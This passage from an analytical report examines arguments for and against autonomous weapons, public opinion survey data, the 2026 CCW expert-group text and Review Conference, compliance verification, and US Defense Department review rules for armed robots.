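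That difference is real, but it is a matter of degree. A munition confined to one trench for five minutes is closer to the artillery shell than to a machine that searches a province for a day. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against long, wide searches for people. It applies to every shot that a sensor triggers only if no machine may ever select a human being, however narrow the limits. Guterres and Spoljaric accept that premise. In 2023 they called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that nobody should cross, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

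### Could robots obey the law better than soldiers?

Another argument for a ban is that machines will kill the wrong people. Article 36 argued that the legal categories don't correspond to anything a sensor can detect. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so depends on context. Detecting a firearm isn't enough to establish this, even with data on the person's clothing, gestures and location. An attacker who is in doubt must presume that the person is protected. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) adds that a person's status can change quickly before a strike, as when a soldier surrenders.

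The American roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known reply. Like Heyns, he noted that robots don't panic or take revenge, and he compared them with actual soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians and prisoners. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and block any that broke them. Arkin did not claim that existing robots could do all this, and he preferred a moratorium to a ban because a permanent ban might prevent better machines from saving lives.

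Article 36 dismissed the governor as an "imaginary" technical fix. That criticism has become less convincing since 2019, because machines now interpret scenes far better. Soldiers also find the legal categories hard to apply, so it isn't enough to show that a machine will make mistakes.

Another weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the governor can only apply the rules to the facts it receives. If the vision software labels a farmer as a fighter, the governor may approve an unlawful attack. The same fault can recur in every copy of the robot, whereas other soldiers don't usually repeat one frightened soldier's mistake. An enemy who learns what the software looks for can exploit it, for instance by making fighters resemble civilians.

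In principle, a trial could test Arkin's claim by putting soldiers and robots in the same ambiguous scenes and counting the wrongful shots by each. But neither Article 36's note nor the ICRC's working paper gives error rates for either group. The working paper offers an expert judgement rather than a measurement. It says that it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and that judgement deserves weight.

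Armies can reduce errors by keeping civilians out of the area, as South Korea might around a border sentry gun. But Article 36 warned that once an army has declared a zone closed, it may expect anyone found there to prove that they are not a target, when the law requires the attacker to establish that they are one. A lost farmer or a deserter would then be at risk because they would have no way to explain why they were there.

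If Arkin is right, the predictability rule is better than an anti-personnel ban, because it would let armies use any machine that had passed a trial. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity would still want the ban, whatever the results.

### Precision, speed and the threshold for war

Supporters of new weapons often say that precision spares civilians. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) replies that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", with no better outcomes for civilians. This is a good reason not to take the supporters' claim on trust, but it doesn't show that precision made things worse, since those wars might have been deadlier with cruder weapons.

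More precise weapons can also lead an army to strike more often. If better aim halves the number of civilians killed per strike, but the army carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that AI helped the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time, and other reports of civilian casualties. Precision concerns where a weapon lands, so a precise weapon can still hit the wrong person. Precision also doesn't require autonomy. A person can choose the target of a laser-guided missile, and an anti-personnel ban would still allow such missiles.

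The argument from speed is stronger, but it applies to fewer weapons. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so a rule that requires a person to choose each target could get them killed. This is a good reason to reject the no-weapons rule for armies, but a poor one to reject an anti-personnel ban, which would not cover missile defences. People on foot rarely move fast enough to require a response at machine speed. The better military argument for letting a weapon select people is that an enemy may jam the radio link the operator needs to approve an attack. The real disagreement is over whether that advantage justifies the risk to civilians and surrendering soldiers.

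Campaigners also fear that robots will make it easier to start a war. In their 2023 appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric argued that autonomous weapons may seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians, and so lower the threshold for conflict, as Global Issues reported. This is plausible because leaders usually have to justify casualties among their own troops. But a remotely piloted aircraft keeps its crew just as safe. If the concern is that war becomes easier to start, only something close to the no-weapons rule would address it, not an anti-personnel ban or a predictability rule.

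### What the public thinks

In early 2026 Jungherr and colleagues conducted a survey about military AI with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy, Finland, China and Taiwan. The polling company Ipsos recruited them from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal, such as analysing satellite images, and three involved lethal force. The most extreme was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

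This system was the least popular use in all nine countries, including China, where overall support for military AI was relatively high. The table shows average ratings in the other eight countries, and average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Both scales run from 1 to 7.

| Country | AI analyses satellite images | AI suggests attack options | AI destroys enemy units with no human involved | "Machines should never" decide on life and death without human control |
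|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. On average, respondents strongly agreed that machines should never decide on life and death alone. Yet the average rating for a machine that does so fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. (The paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5.) The question's wording may explain part of this, because it described a defensive system and used the phrase "enemy units", which may suggest tanks more than people. Jungherr and colleagues expected that an offensive weapon would have drawn more principled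 opposition. Many respondents also gave no rating for this system, from about a tenth in Taiwan to a third in France.

In the survey, each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society went with 0.45 points more support for military AI across all six uses. Each extra point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to accept military force, went with 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to the overall score. It did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system, but perceived benefits were still about four times as strong a predictor. These are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show that enthusiasm for AI causes people to accept autonomous weapons.

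Public opinion matters to the law at least through the Martens Clause, which Human Rights Watch invokes. Where no treaty applies, the clause keeps people protected by principles derived partly from "the dictates of public conscience". It doesn't specify which question to ask the public, so campaigners could cite the high agreement with the general principle, and a defence ministry could cite the lukewarm acceptance of the actual system.

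A government can reasonably conclude from the survey that limits on autonomous killing would have more public support than limits on military AI in general. The survey can't show whether a weapon will recognise a surrender. Majority opinion also can't settle whether the weapon wrongs the people it kills, especially as the sample didn't include Ukraine and other places at war.

### The Red Cross proposal and the December argument

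The ICRC would ban only two kinds of autonomous weapons: those that are unpredictable and those that target people. It would restrict where, for how long and against which targets armies may use the rest. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that ICRC expert Laurent Gisel called these two categories "the most unacceptable".

In its August working paper, the ICRC asked states to add two provisions to the GGE's draft. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. A target profile is the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. The wording closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The provision covers weapons "designed or used" this way, so an army couldn't avoid the ban by loading a human target profile into a munition built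 to attack tanks.

The other provision would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Under IHL, an object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. Missiles, tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature. A civilian bus becomes a target only through its use, such as carrying troops, and regains its protection when it goes back to carrying civilians. An autonomous weapon launched while the bus was carrying troops might still destroy it after that. The risk is much lower with a tank, which doesn't turn into a civilian object between launch and impact. An army could still attack the bus while it carried troops, but a person would have to select it.

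According to the working paper, if armies develop anti-personnel autonomous weapons, police may adopt them too, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups may also acquire or modify them.

The two provisions work better together. A weapon that attacks motorcycles might escape a ban on human target profiles, but the other provision would rule it out because a motorcycle isn't military by nature. Both provisions would still allow a weapon like the Harpy to attack a military radar next to a school, provided that it could tell military radars from civilian ones. The ICRC's limits on area, duration and scale are meant to deal with that. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a weapon that attacks tanks may differ from one that attacks people only by a software file.

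Both provisions were missing from the draft. Earlier versions, including the one from December 2025, had contained the limit to military objectives by nature. In November 2026, the CCW's Review Conference failed to agree on what the ICRC (2026) called a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, argued that states urgently need to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

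One argument for raising the ban now is that states have not yet started negotiating a treaty text, and a ban left out of the opening draft may be harder to add later. But the draft came out of a consensus process, and insisting on the ban before talks begin could give reluctant states a reason to refuse them altogether. In August, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots urged states to start negotiating from the existing draft and add the ban during the talks, without making it a condition for starting, which seems the better approach.

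The ICRC's favourite precedent is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before those weapons had spread. It may be too late to do the same for autonomous weapons, which the ICRC says are already "spreading fast". Landmines are a closer parallel. According to the ICRC's position paper, states first restricted them and only later banned anti-personnel mines completely. A government that wants the stricter rule sooner can adopt both provisions as national policy and write them into its contracts with arms manufacturers.

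## What international law requires and what states agreed in 2026

A government can adopt any of these limits as its own policy, but international law already imposes some of them. IHL binds every army that uses an autonomous weapon. The text that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 is not legally binding, although all 128 parties to the CCW accepted it.

### What already binds armies

International humanitarian law places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", in the words of the December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems. A commander who launches a weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus cannot defend a strike on a bus by arguing that software chose the target.

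No rule of IHL explicitly requires human control of a weapon, and governments disagree about how far the existing rules imply it. In September 2026 Israel and Australia argued that human control is a way of complying with the law, not an obligation in itself. The ICRC accepted that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but argued that it does require people to control the weapon's effects in each attack, so they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The exchange appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks.

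The ICRC's conclusion is hard to avoid, because a commander who has no idea what a weapon will do cannot weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. But the law does not require perfect foresight. Singapore pointed out that IHL concerns expected effects. If a commander had good reason to think a road was empty, a bus that appears unexpectedly does not make the attack unlawful.

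Norway raised the harder case of circumstances that change during an attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires constant care to spare civilians, so commanders may have to reconsider an attack already under way. For example, a unit might launch a Harpy at nine o'clock and learn at ten that refugees have camped beside the radar. The unit should call the weapon off if it can. If it can't, it could only have taken care before the launch, which is a good legal reason to keep such flights short.

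Not every state has accepted these rules in the same form. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. According to the United Nations transcript of the GGE's last day, Türkiye said that joining the consensus did not mean it recognised the rules in the text as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed.

States first reached consensus on autonomous weapons in 2019, with 11 guiding principles. They agreed that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of force "must be retained" (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). The GGE's report that year added that people must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions through a responsible chain of command. These were political commitments that established that somebody had to be responsible but explained little about what that person had to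 know or be able to do. The GGE spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 trying to work that out.

### The definition and "loss of life"

The GGE's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. Its most basic part is the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, now in paragraph 25 of the adopted report, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari analysed in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The system must be "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target without intervention by the person operating it, in a way that "results in loss of life".

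The main definition in the December 2025 draft did not mention death, and the draft stated that an autonomous weapon used only to injure people or damage objects still fell within the definition. When the final session opened on 31 August, the Chair's list of unresolved issues included requests to add lethality, according to the United Nations transcript.

The addition excludes weapons that cannot kill from the definition, such as a drone that can only tangle another drone's propellers in a net, or a robot that can only stun or blind people. Excluding the robot is more serious, because a machine that injures people without human approval raises many of the same objections as one that kills them.

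A narrow reading of "loss of life" could exclude far more. A government might argue that its munition targets tanks and not lives, or that a particular tank was empty. Shortly before adoption, the Chair put on the record the understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including how the weapon engages its target. The weapon's design purpose and main function do not matter, and the GGE had considered and rejected proposals based on them. A munition that can kill a tank crew therefore counts even when it hits an empty tank. But the Chair's explanation is in the meeting's record and not in the quoted definition, so a government could still try the narrower reading in later negotiations.

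The definition depends on what a weapon can do, so a sentry gun still meets it after a veto button is added. On the same reading, a ship's gun with an automatic mode counts as autonomous even while the crew is firing it by hand.

The Chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have picked and a category of targets from which the machine picks. A salvo fired at a line of tanks that an officer has identified may therefore fall outside the definition, while a Brimstone missile searching a kill box falls inside it. Drafters of national rules could usefully copy this distinction because it depends on what the officer decided.

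Sari's main criticism concerns the words "operating together". Earlier drafts used "functionally integrated", which covered only parts that the weapon needed in order to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The new phrase is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer may confirm it and a distant launcher may fire, and these roles can change from hour to hour. Each of these parts might now count as a component of an autonomous weapon and need a legal review. The Chair thought the old and new wording meant the same thing, but Sari doubted this. The broader reading is safer for a deployer, because a sensor error can kill people just as a launcher error can.

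### What happened to the prohibitions

The December draft banned the use of weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering, the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and attacks on civilians. The Chair reported no change to these three bans when he presented a revised draft on 3 September, and France praised the adopted report for its clear prohibitions. The bans largely repeat existing law, which probably made them easier to accept.

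A fourth clause, which would have applied long before a battle, said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. The Chair deleted it on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the Chair feared that "should" would weaken states' existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of exported weapons reaching someone other than the intended recipient.

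Without the clause, the bans cover an army that uses an unlawful weapon but not a country that builds and sells one.

### The argument over human control

Early drafts were stronger. The November 2024 text would have banned systems that operate without context-appropriate human control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the text said only that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. In 2026 the GGE reordered the phrase to put control first, so "human" now describes only the judgement.

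Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the United States opposed treating judgement and control as a single package in 2025 because states understood the combined term differently. Israel said the pairing encouraged people to read it as a demand for continuous human control. Britain preferred the new order because armies also control weapons through design, procedures and technical limits.

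Pakistan objected that "control" on its own might suggest a machine could control itself. Finland came close to saying this in the same debate when it argued that a weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could abort an attack after a person no longer could. Such a feature might well save lives, but it would be a safety device rather than human control, and the reversed phrase makes the two easier to confuse.

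States also disagreed about what a person must be able to do after launch. The Chair had suggested that people control a weapon directly or indirectly "provided they determine" beforehand that its use will be lawful. Norway and Pakistan feared that a good-faith decision before launch would then be enough, whatever the weapon did next. Pakistan distinguished care, or how a commander behaves, from capacity, or the ability to act; a careful commander may still have no means of stopping the weapon.

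Ireland proposed that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds, and Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. These are fair objections to a demand for constant control, but Norway answered that it was asking only that a person be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon at the point when the law requires one. That version would allow a fast missile defence but make it hard to justify a munition that circles for hours and cannot be recalled.

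The adopted text does say that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, as Italy noted afterwards.

### The measures that were supposed to make control real

The December draft also listed practical measures. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged states to keep them. The table shows the positions that states and the ICRC took on 1 September.

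| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Who objected, and how | Who defended it |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing legal duties and regard for ethics | China called "responsible" subjective but offered flexibility. Israel wanted to keep the chain of command and drop the rest. | The United Arab Emirates. The United States called a chain of command always necessary. |
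| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | China wanted to keep only the types of target. Israel wanted to present the limits as examples. | The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway, who also wanted the number of engagements restored after the Chair suggested dropping it |
| No significant change to the mission by the machine without a person | The United States saw legal and practical problems. China feared constant human control. Israel would rule out only changes that violate IHL. | The United Arab Emirates. Belgium wanted a stricter version. |
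| Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself | The United States wanted this only "to the extent feasible", and China only "as needed". | The United Arab Emirates and Sri Lanka |

China wanted human control to be a core element of the text and supported the older, stronger phrase, but resisted specific limits on how long and where a weapon may operate. The United States disliked the general phrase but named three measures it considered always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. The American list would be more useful to an operator, though it leaves open how much of each measure is enough.

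States also disagreed about whether the measures were mandatory. Israel, Canada and Australia saw them as tools to choose from according to the circumstances. The ICRC thought that every autonomous weapon needed all of them, even if the details varied, and pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or flight time anyway. Pakistan suggested that if states could not make the measures mandatory, they should at least not call them optional.

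Negotiators seem to have dropped the limit on changes to the mission in the last few hours of the talks. It was still in the draft on the afternoon of 4 September, when Türkiye said it understood the clause to allow autonomous navigation and self-protection. The Chair then "stopped the clock", a way for diplomats to continue past a deadline, and told delegates to return at half past seven. A week later, at the preparatory meeting for November's conference, France listed this limit among the elements missing from the report, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

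This was probably the most damaging cut, because control before launch depends on the weapon carrying out the mission that someone approved. Suppose a commander approves a 20-minute search for radars in an area of ten square kilometres. If the weapon finds nothing and widens the search to forty square kilometres, it enters places the commander never considered. Türkiye was right that a weapon needs some freedom to steer around obstacles. A rule could allow that and still require a person to approve any change to the targets, area or duration. Belgium wanted that person to be someone operating the weapon, so that a manufacturer's employee couldn't approve the change from an office.

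France also said that reviews of modified weapons, technical details of testing and the practical side of accountability were missing. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of some guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice.

### Command and accountability

The December draft required states to ensure that individuals answered for the use of these weapons, partly by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". It also required effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting possible violations, and advised states to provide understandable controls, instructions and training.

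On 3 September the Chair rewrote the paragraphs on accountability to reflect states' different obligations, and reduced one paragraph to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The adopted report still contains measures on responsibility and accountability. But France's remark suggests that it lets armies decide much of how these should work, so an army with weak investigations can endorse the text without improving them.

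Even the report's firmest wording creates no new duty. Türkiye said it understood "must" throughout the text to describe obligations that states already had. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not reflect all the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. That seems reasonable, since the definition and the bans provide a starting point and negotiators can restore the missing measures from the earlier drafts.

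### The November Review Conference

The GGE asked the CCW's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, to endorse the group's text and decide by consensus what to do next. Most of the public pressure was for a treaty. Partway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour.

The 2026 UN arms conference did not give states a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. The experts will instead keep drafting rules until 2028, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The conference left them to recommend whether those rules should be legally binding. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous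 weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) described the result in much the same terms as its title.

The table gives the positions of seven governments to show the range of views. They stated these positions in August and September, except for the American and Russian opposition, which came in November.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Wanted several more years of expert work, with more sessions each year and technical subgroups. Opposed a treaty mandate in November. |
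| Russia | Saw no convincing case for new bans or limits, and would let each state choose its own form of human control. Opposed a treaty mandate in November. |
| China | Wanted a new mandate that every state could accept. |
| Britain | Wanted a mandate that built on the GGE's text and preserved consensus, without specifying a treaty. |
| Austria | Wanted to negotiate a protocol, and said that another round of discussion would not settle the open issues. |
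| Peru | Joined 38 other parties in calling the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Its ambassador was also due to chair the conference's committee on these weapons. |
| Türkiye | Rejected the text as a basis for a binding treaty, or a step towards one. |

Under the consensus rule, a single government can block a decision that nearly all the others support. The rule also affects the wording, since delegates who want any text have to satisfy the most reluctant government. The GGE also works by consensus, so the states that refused a treaty mandate in November can block a recommendation for binding rules in 2028.

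But the rule also has the advantage of keeping the main military powers in the talks. Russia and Türkiye accepted a definition of autonomous weapons in September partly because it committed them to nothing. Supporters of a treaty could move to a forum that decides by majority, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines, but not all of them want to. South Africa argued for a negotiating mandate but warned against taking the subject elsewhere, because rival processes could deepen the divisions.

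### Votes in New York and words in Shenzhen

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how many governments want action. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it passed another by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 states voted for the 2025 resolution in committee. That resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete the GGE's text "with a view to future negotiation".

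These resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would, and their content is milder than the vote totals may suggest. The 2025 resolution of the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL, a rule that Russia and the United States also accept. A vote for it is therefore weak evidence that a government would accept limits on its own lawful weapons.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*, published in December, that China's account referred to keeping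 AI "always under human control". Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details.

The two governments may well have agreed on something, but officers in either army can't apply it until the governments publish it. "Involved" is also a very low standard, which just switching on a Harpy would meet. The Chinese phrase sounds stricter, but in Geneva China used similar language while resisting limits on duration and area.

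### What a binding protocol would add

A protocol that only copied the September text would change little for states that already accept all the rules it repeats. It would matter more for a state like Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I and would take on new written duties by joining the new protocol.

Restoring the provisions the experts removed would bring larger gains. A ban on making and transferring unlawful weapons would apply to exporters before the weapons were used. Fixed limits on area, time and the number of strikes would give commanders a more definite rule than a duty to use good judgement. Negotiators could also add the ICRC's ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which existing law does not contain.

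Russia and Israel consider existing law sufficient, and Russia argues that autonomous weapons may reduce harm in war. India worries that new rules could stigmatise useful technology. Austria replied that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. The September debate supports Austria, because lawyers from dozens of governments could not agree whether a commander must be able to act on a new judgement after launch. A protocol could settle that question, which an officer in the field is unlikely to resolve alone.

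A protocol would bind only the states that joined it. Without the United States, Russia or China, a strict protocol would leave many of the most advanced weapons unregulated. A weak one that all three joined might add nothing to existing law. If positions don't change by 2028, supporters of a treaty will have to choose between these outcomes. The strict version looks more useful if enough arms producers are willing to join, because it would at least regulate their exports and set a standard that other states could adopt later.

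### Could anyone check compliance?

Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify by counting weapons or searching factories, as inspectors can for missiles and banned chemicals, because an army can change a weapon's targeting software after the inspectors leave. Governments also guard their software. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the GGE's report should require states to share source code or training data.

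Limits on use are easier to check than limits on design. Suppose a protocol let a munition search ten square kilometres for 30 minutes and strike twice before someone had to authorise it again. Witnesses on the ground could time the flight and count the strikes without seeing its code. A limit on the number of engagements would be especially easy to observe, which is another reason to restore it. Outside observers could not measure compliance with a general duty to exercise context-appropriate judgement.

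The attacker's own records could supply the rest. For each mission, the launching unit could log who approved it, the permitted targets, the area and the time limit. It could then send an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that no longer matches if someone alters the log. The log would stay secret unless somebody alleged a violation. A matching fingerprint would show that nobody had changed the log since the unit sent the fingerprint, but not that the log was accurate when written. To check that, investigators would have to compare it with wreckage, videos and witness accounts.

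Much of the checking would have to happen after a war, because few armies would open such files to outsiders during one. The United States has proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply IHL to these weapons, and India wants the GGE to discuss how countries put the agreed principles into practice. Such exchanges can expose a government that has no procedures, but they won't show whether a unit followed its procedures on a particular mission. A protocol would therefore need to require armies to preserve mission files and investigate suspicious strikes, as the December draft began to do.

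## Reviewing and approving an armed robot

A government has to decide whether to field an armed robot before any unit uses it. Suppose an army wants a tracked robot with a machine gun to guard an ammunition depot. In the first version, a soldier picks every target on a screen and the robot only aims. A year later, the manufacturer offers a software update that lets the robot pick targets itself. The army would be wrong to treat this update as routine maintenance, even though the gun and tracks stay the same.

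### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty falls on the state, not the manufacturer, so an army that buys a robot abroad can't simply rely on the seller's review. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States never ratified it, but its own policy requires a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under domestic and international law.

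Reviewers usually begin by asking whether a treaty bans this type of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. The first version of the depot robot raises few problems, because its machine gun is an ordinary weapon and a soldier decides whom to shoot.

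The second version is harder to review because its software does part of the work of telling lawful targets from people who must not be attacked. With a rifle, reviewers can leave that to the soldier who will fire it. For this robot, they need to know how often the software misidentifies a driver delivering shells as an attacker, and whether it detects when someone is surrendering. They might approve the robot only for use against vehicles, or only inside the fence. How far such an approval can be relied on depends on the quality of the tests and the unit's willingness to keep to the conditions.

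The ICRC has long advised states to review a weapon again after modifying it, which is especially important when the modification is to software. Retraining the robot to recognise a new enemy truck, for example, may also make it worse at recognising ambulances. If the robot keeps learning in the field, its behaviour can move away from what the reviewers approved without anyone submitting a change. The simplest solution is to freeze the software during operations and review each new version before loading it. The UN text of September 2026 left out reviews of modified weapons, so these reviews depend on national rules.

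Article 36 doesn't require a state to disclose its review to anyone, so outsiders can't tell whether the review was careful or perfunctory.

### What American policy asks for

The most detailed public procedure is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't ban lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

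According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this phrase refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot. A commander who studies the depot and its surroundings before switching the robot on for the night may have exercised enough judgement even if nobody watches it. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clearing up its ambiguity.

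Other, more specific parts of the directive require the weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else to stop or request more input from the operator. This requirement is close to the limit on mission changes that negotiators dropped from the UN text. The controls must also show trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the machine will.

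### Which versions need senior approval

All armed robots go through testing and legal review, but only some need approval from the department's most senior officials. The table shows how the directive applies to several versions of the depot robot.

| Version | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Carries only cameras | No | The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms |
| A soldier selects each target and the robot aims | No | It is semi-autonomous and has no autonomous mode |
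| Shoots down a swarm of drones attacking the staffed depot, while a soldier can stop it | No | Supervised local defence against objects is exempt |
| Only jams the drones' electronics | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects is exempt |
| Fires at people near the fence, while a soldier can stop it | Yes | The exemption for local defence covers only objects |
| Leaves the depot and searches a road for enemy vehicles | Yes | This is no longer local defence |

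Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles against objects. The American military thus accepts arming one machine to protect another, which the British robotics principles reject for civilian life.

The software update in the example triggers a review even if soldiers plan to keep choosing the targets themselves, because the directive covers any weapon that has an autonomous mode. Commanders also may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption. For example, a unit with an approved anti-drone gun can't decide on its own to let the gun select people as targets.

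When the directive requires a senior review, officials conduct it twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check the design, the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. For this second approval, the legal review must be complete, and trials must have shown that operators can exercise judgement when using the weapon and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

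An approved weapon has to go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. This is a good list, because moving the depot robot from a desert to a town can matter as much as rewriting its code. But somebody has to judge whether a change is substantial, and a programme office that wants to avoid a second review has a reason to describe each update as small, even though many small updates could add up to a different weapon.

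In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Even with a waiver, other parts of the directive still require testing and a legal review of the weapon.

The procedure's main weakness is that all the signatories work for the department that wants the weapon.

### Whether the 2023 version still applies, and what Congress must hear

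The January 2023 directive replaced the 2012 one, and the Congressional Research Service still described it as current policy in April 2026. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still urging the Pentagon to update its definitions. No replacement or amendment appears to have become public since, though one would not be surprising. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order of 9 January, which told the department to insist on "any lawful use" of the AI it buys, implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

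Congress has so far set reporting requirements for the department but has not limited which weapons it may approve. Under a law for fiscal year 2024, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The fiscal year 2025 law requires an annual report through 2029 that lists every lethal autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved and every one that received a waiver, with dates. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* added a requirement to report each waiver within 30 days, including the reasons, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. It also added legal reviews to the annual report.

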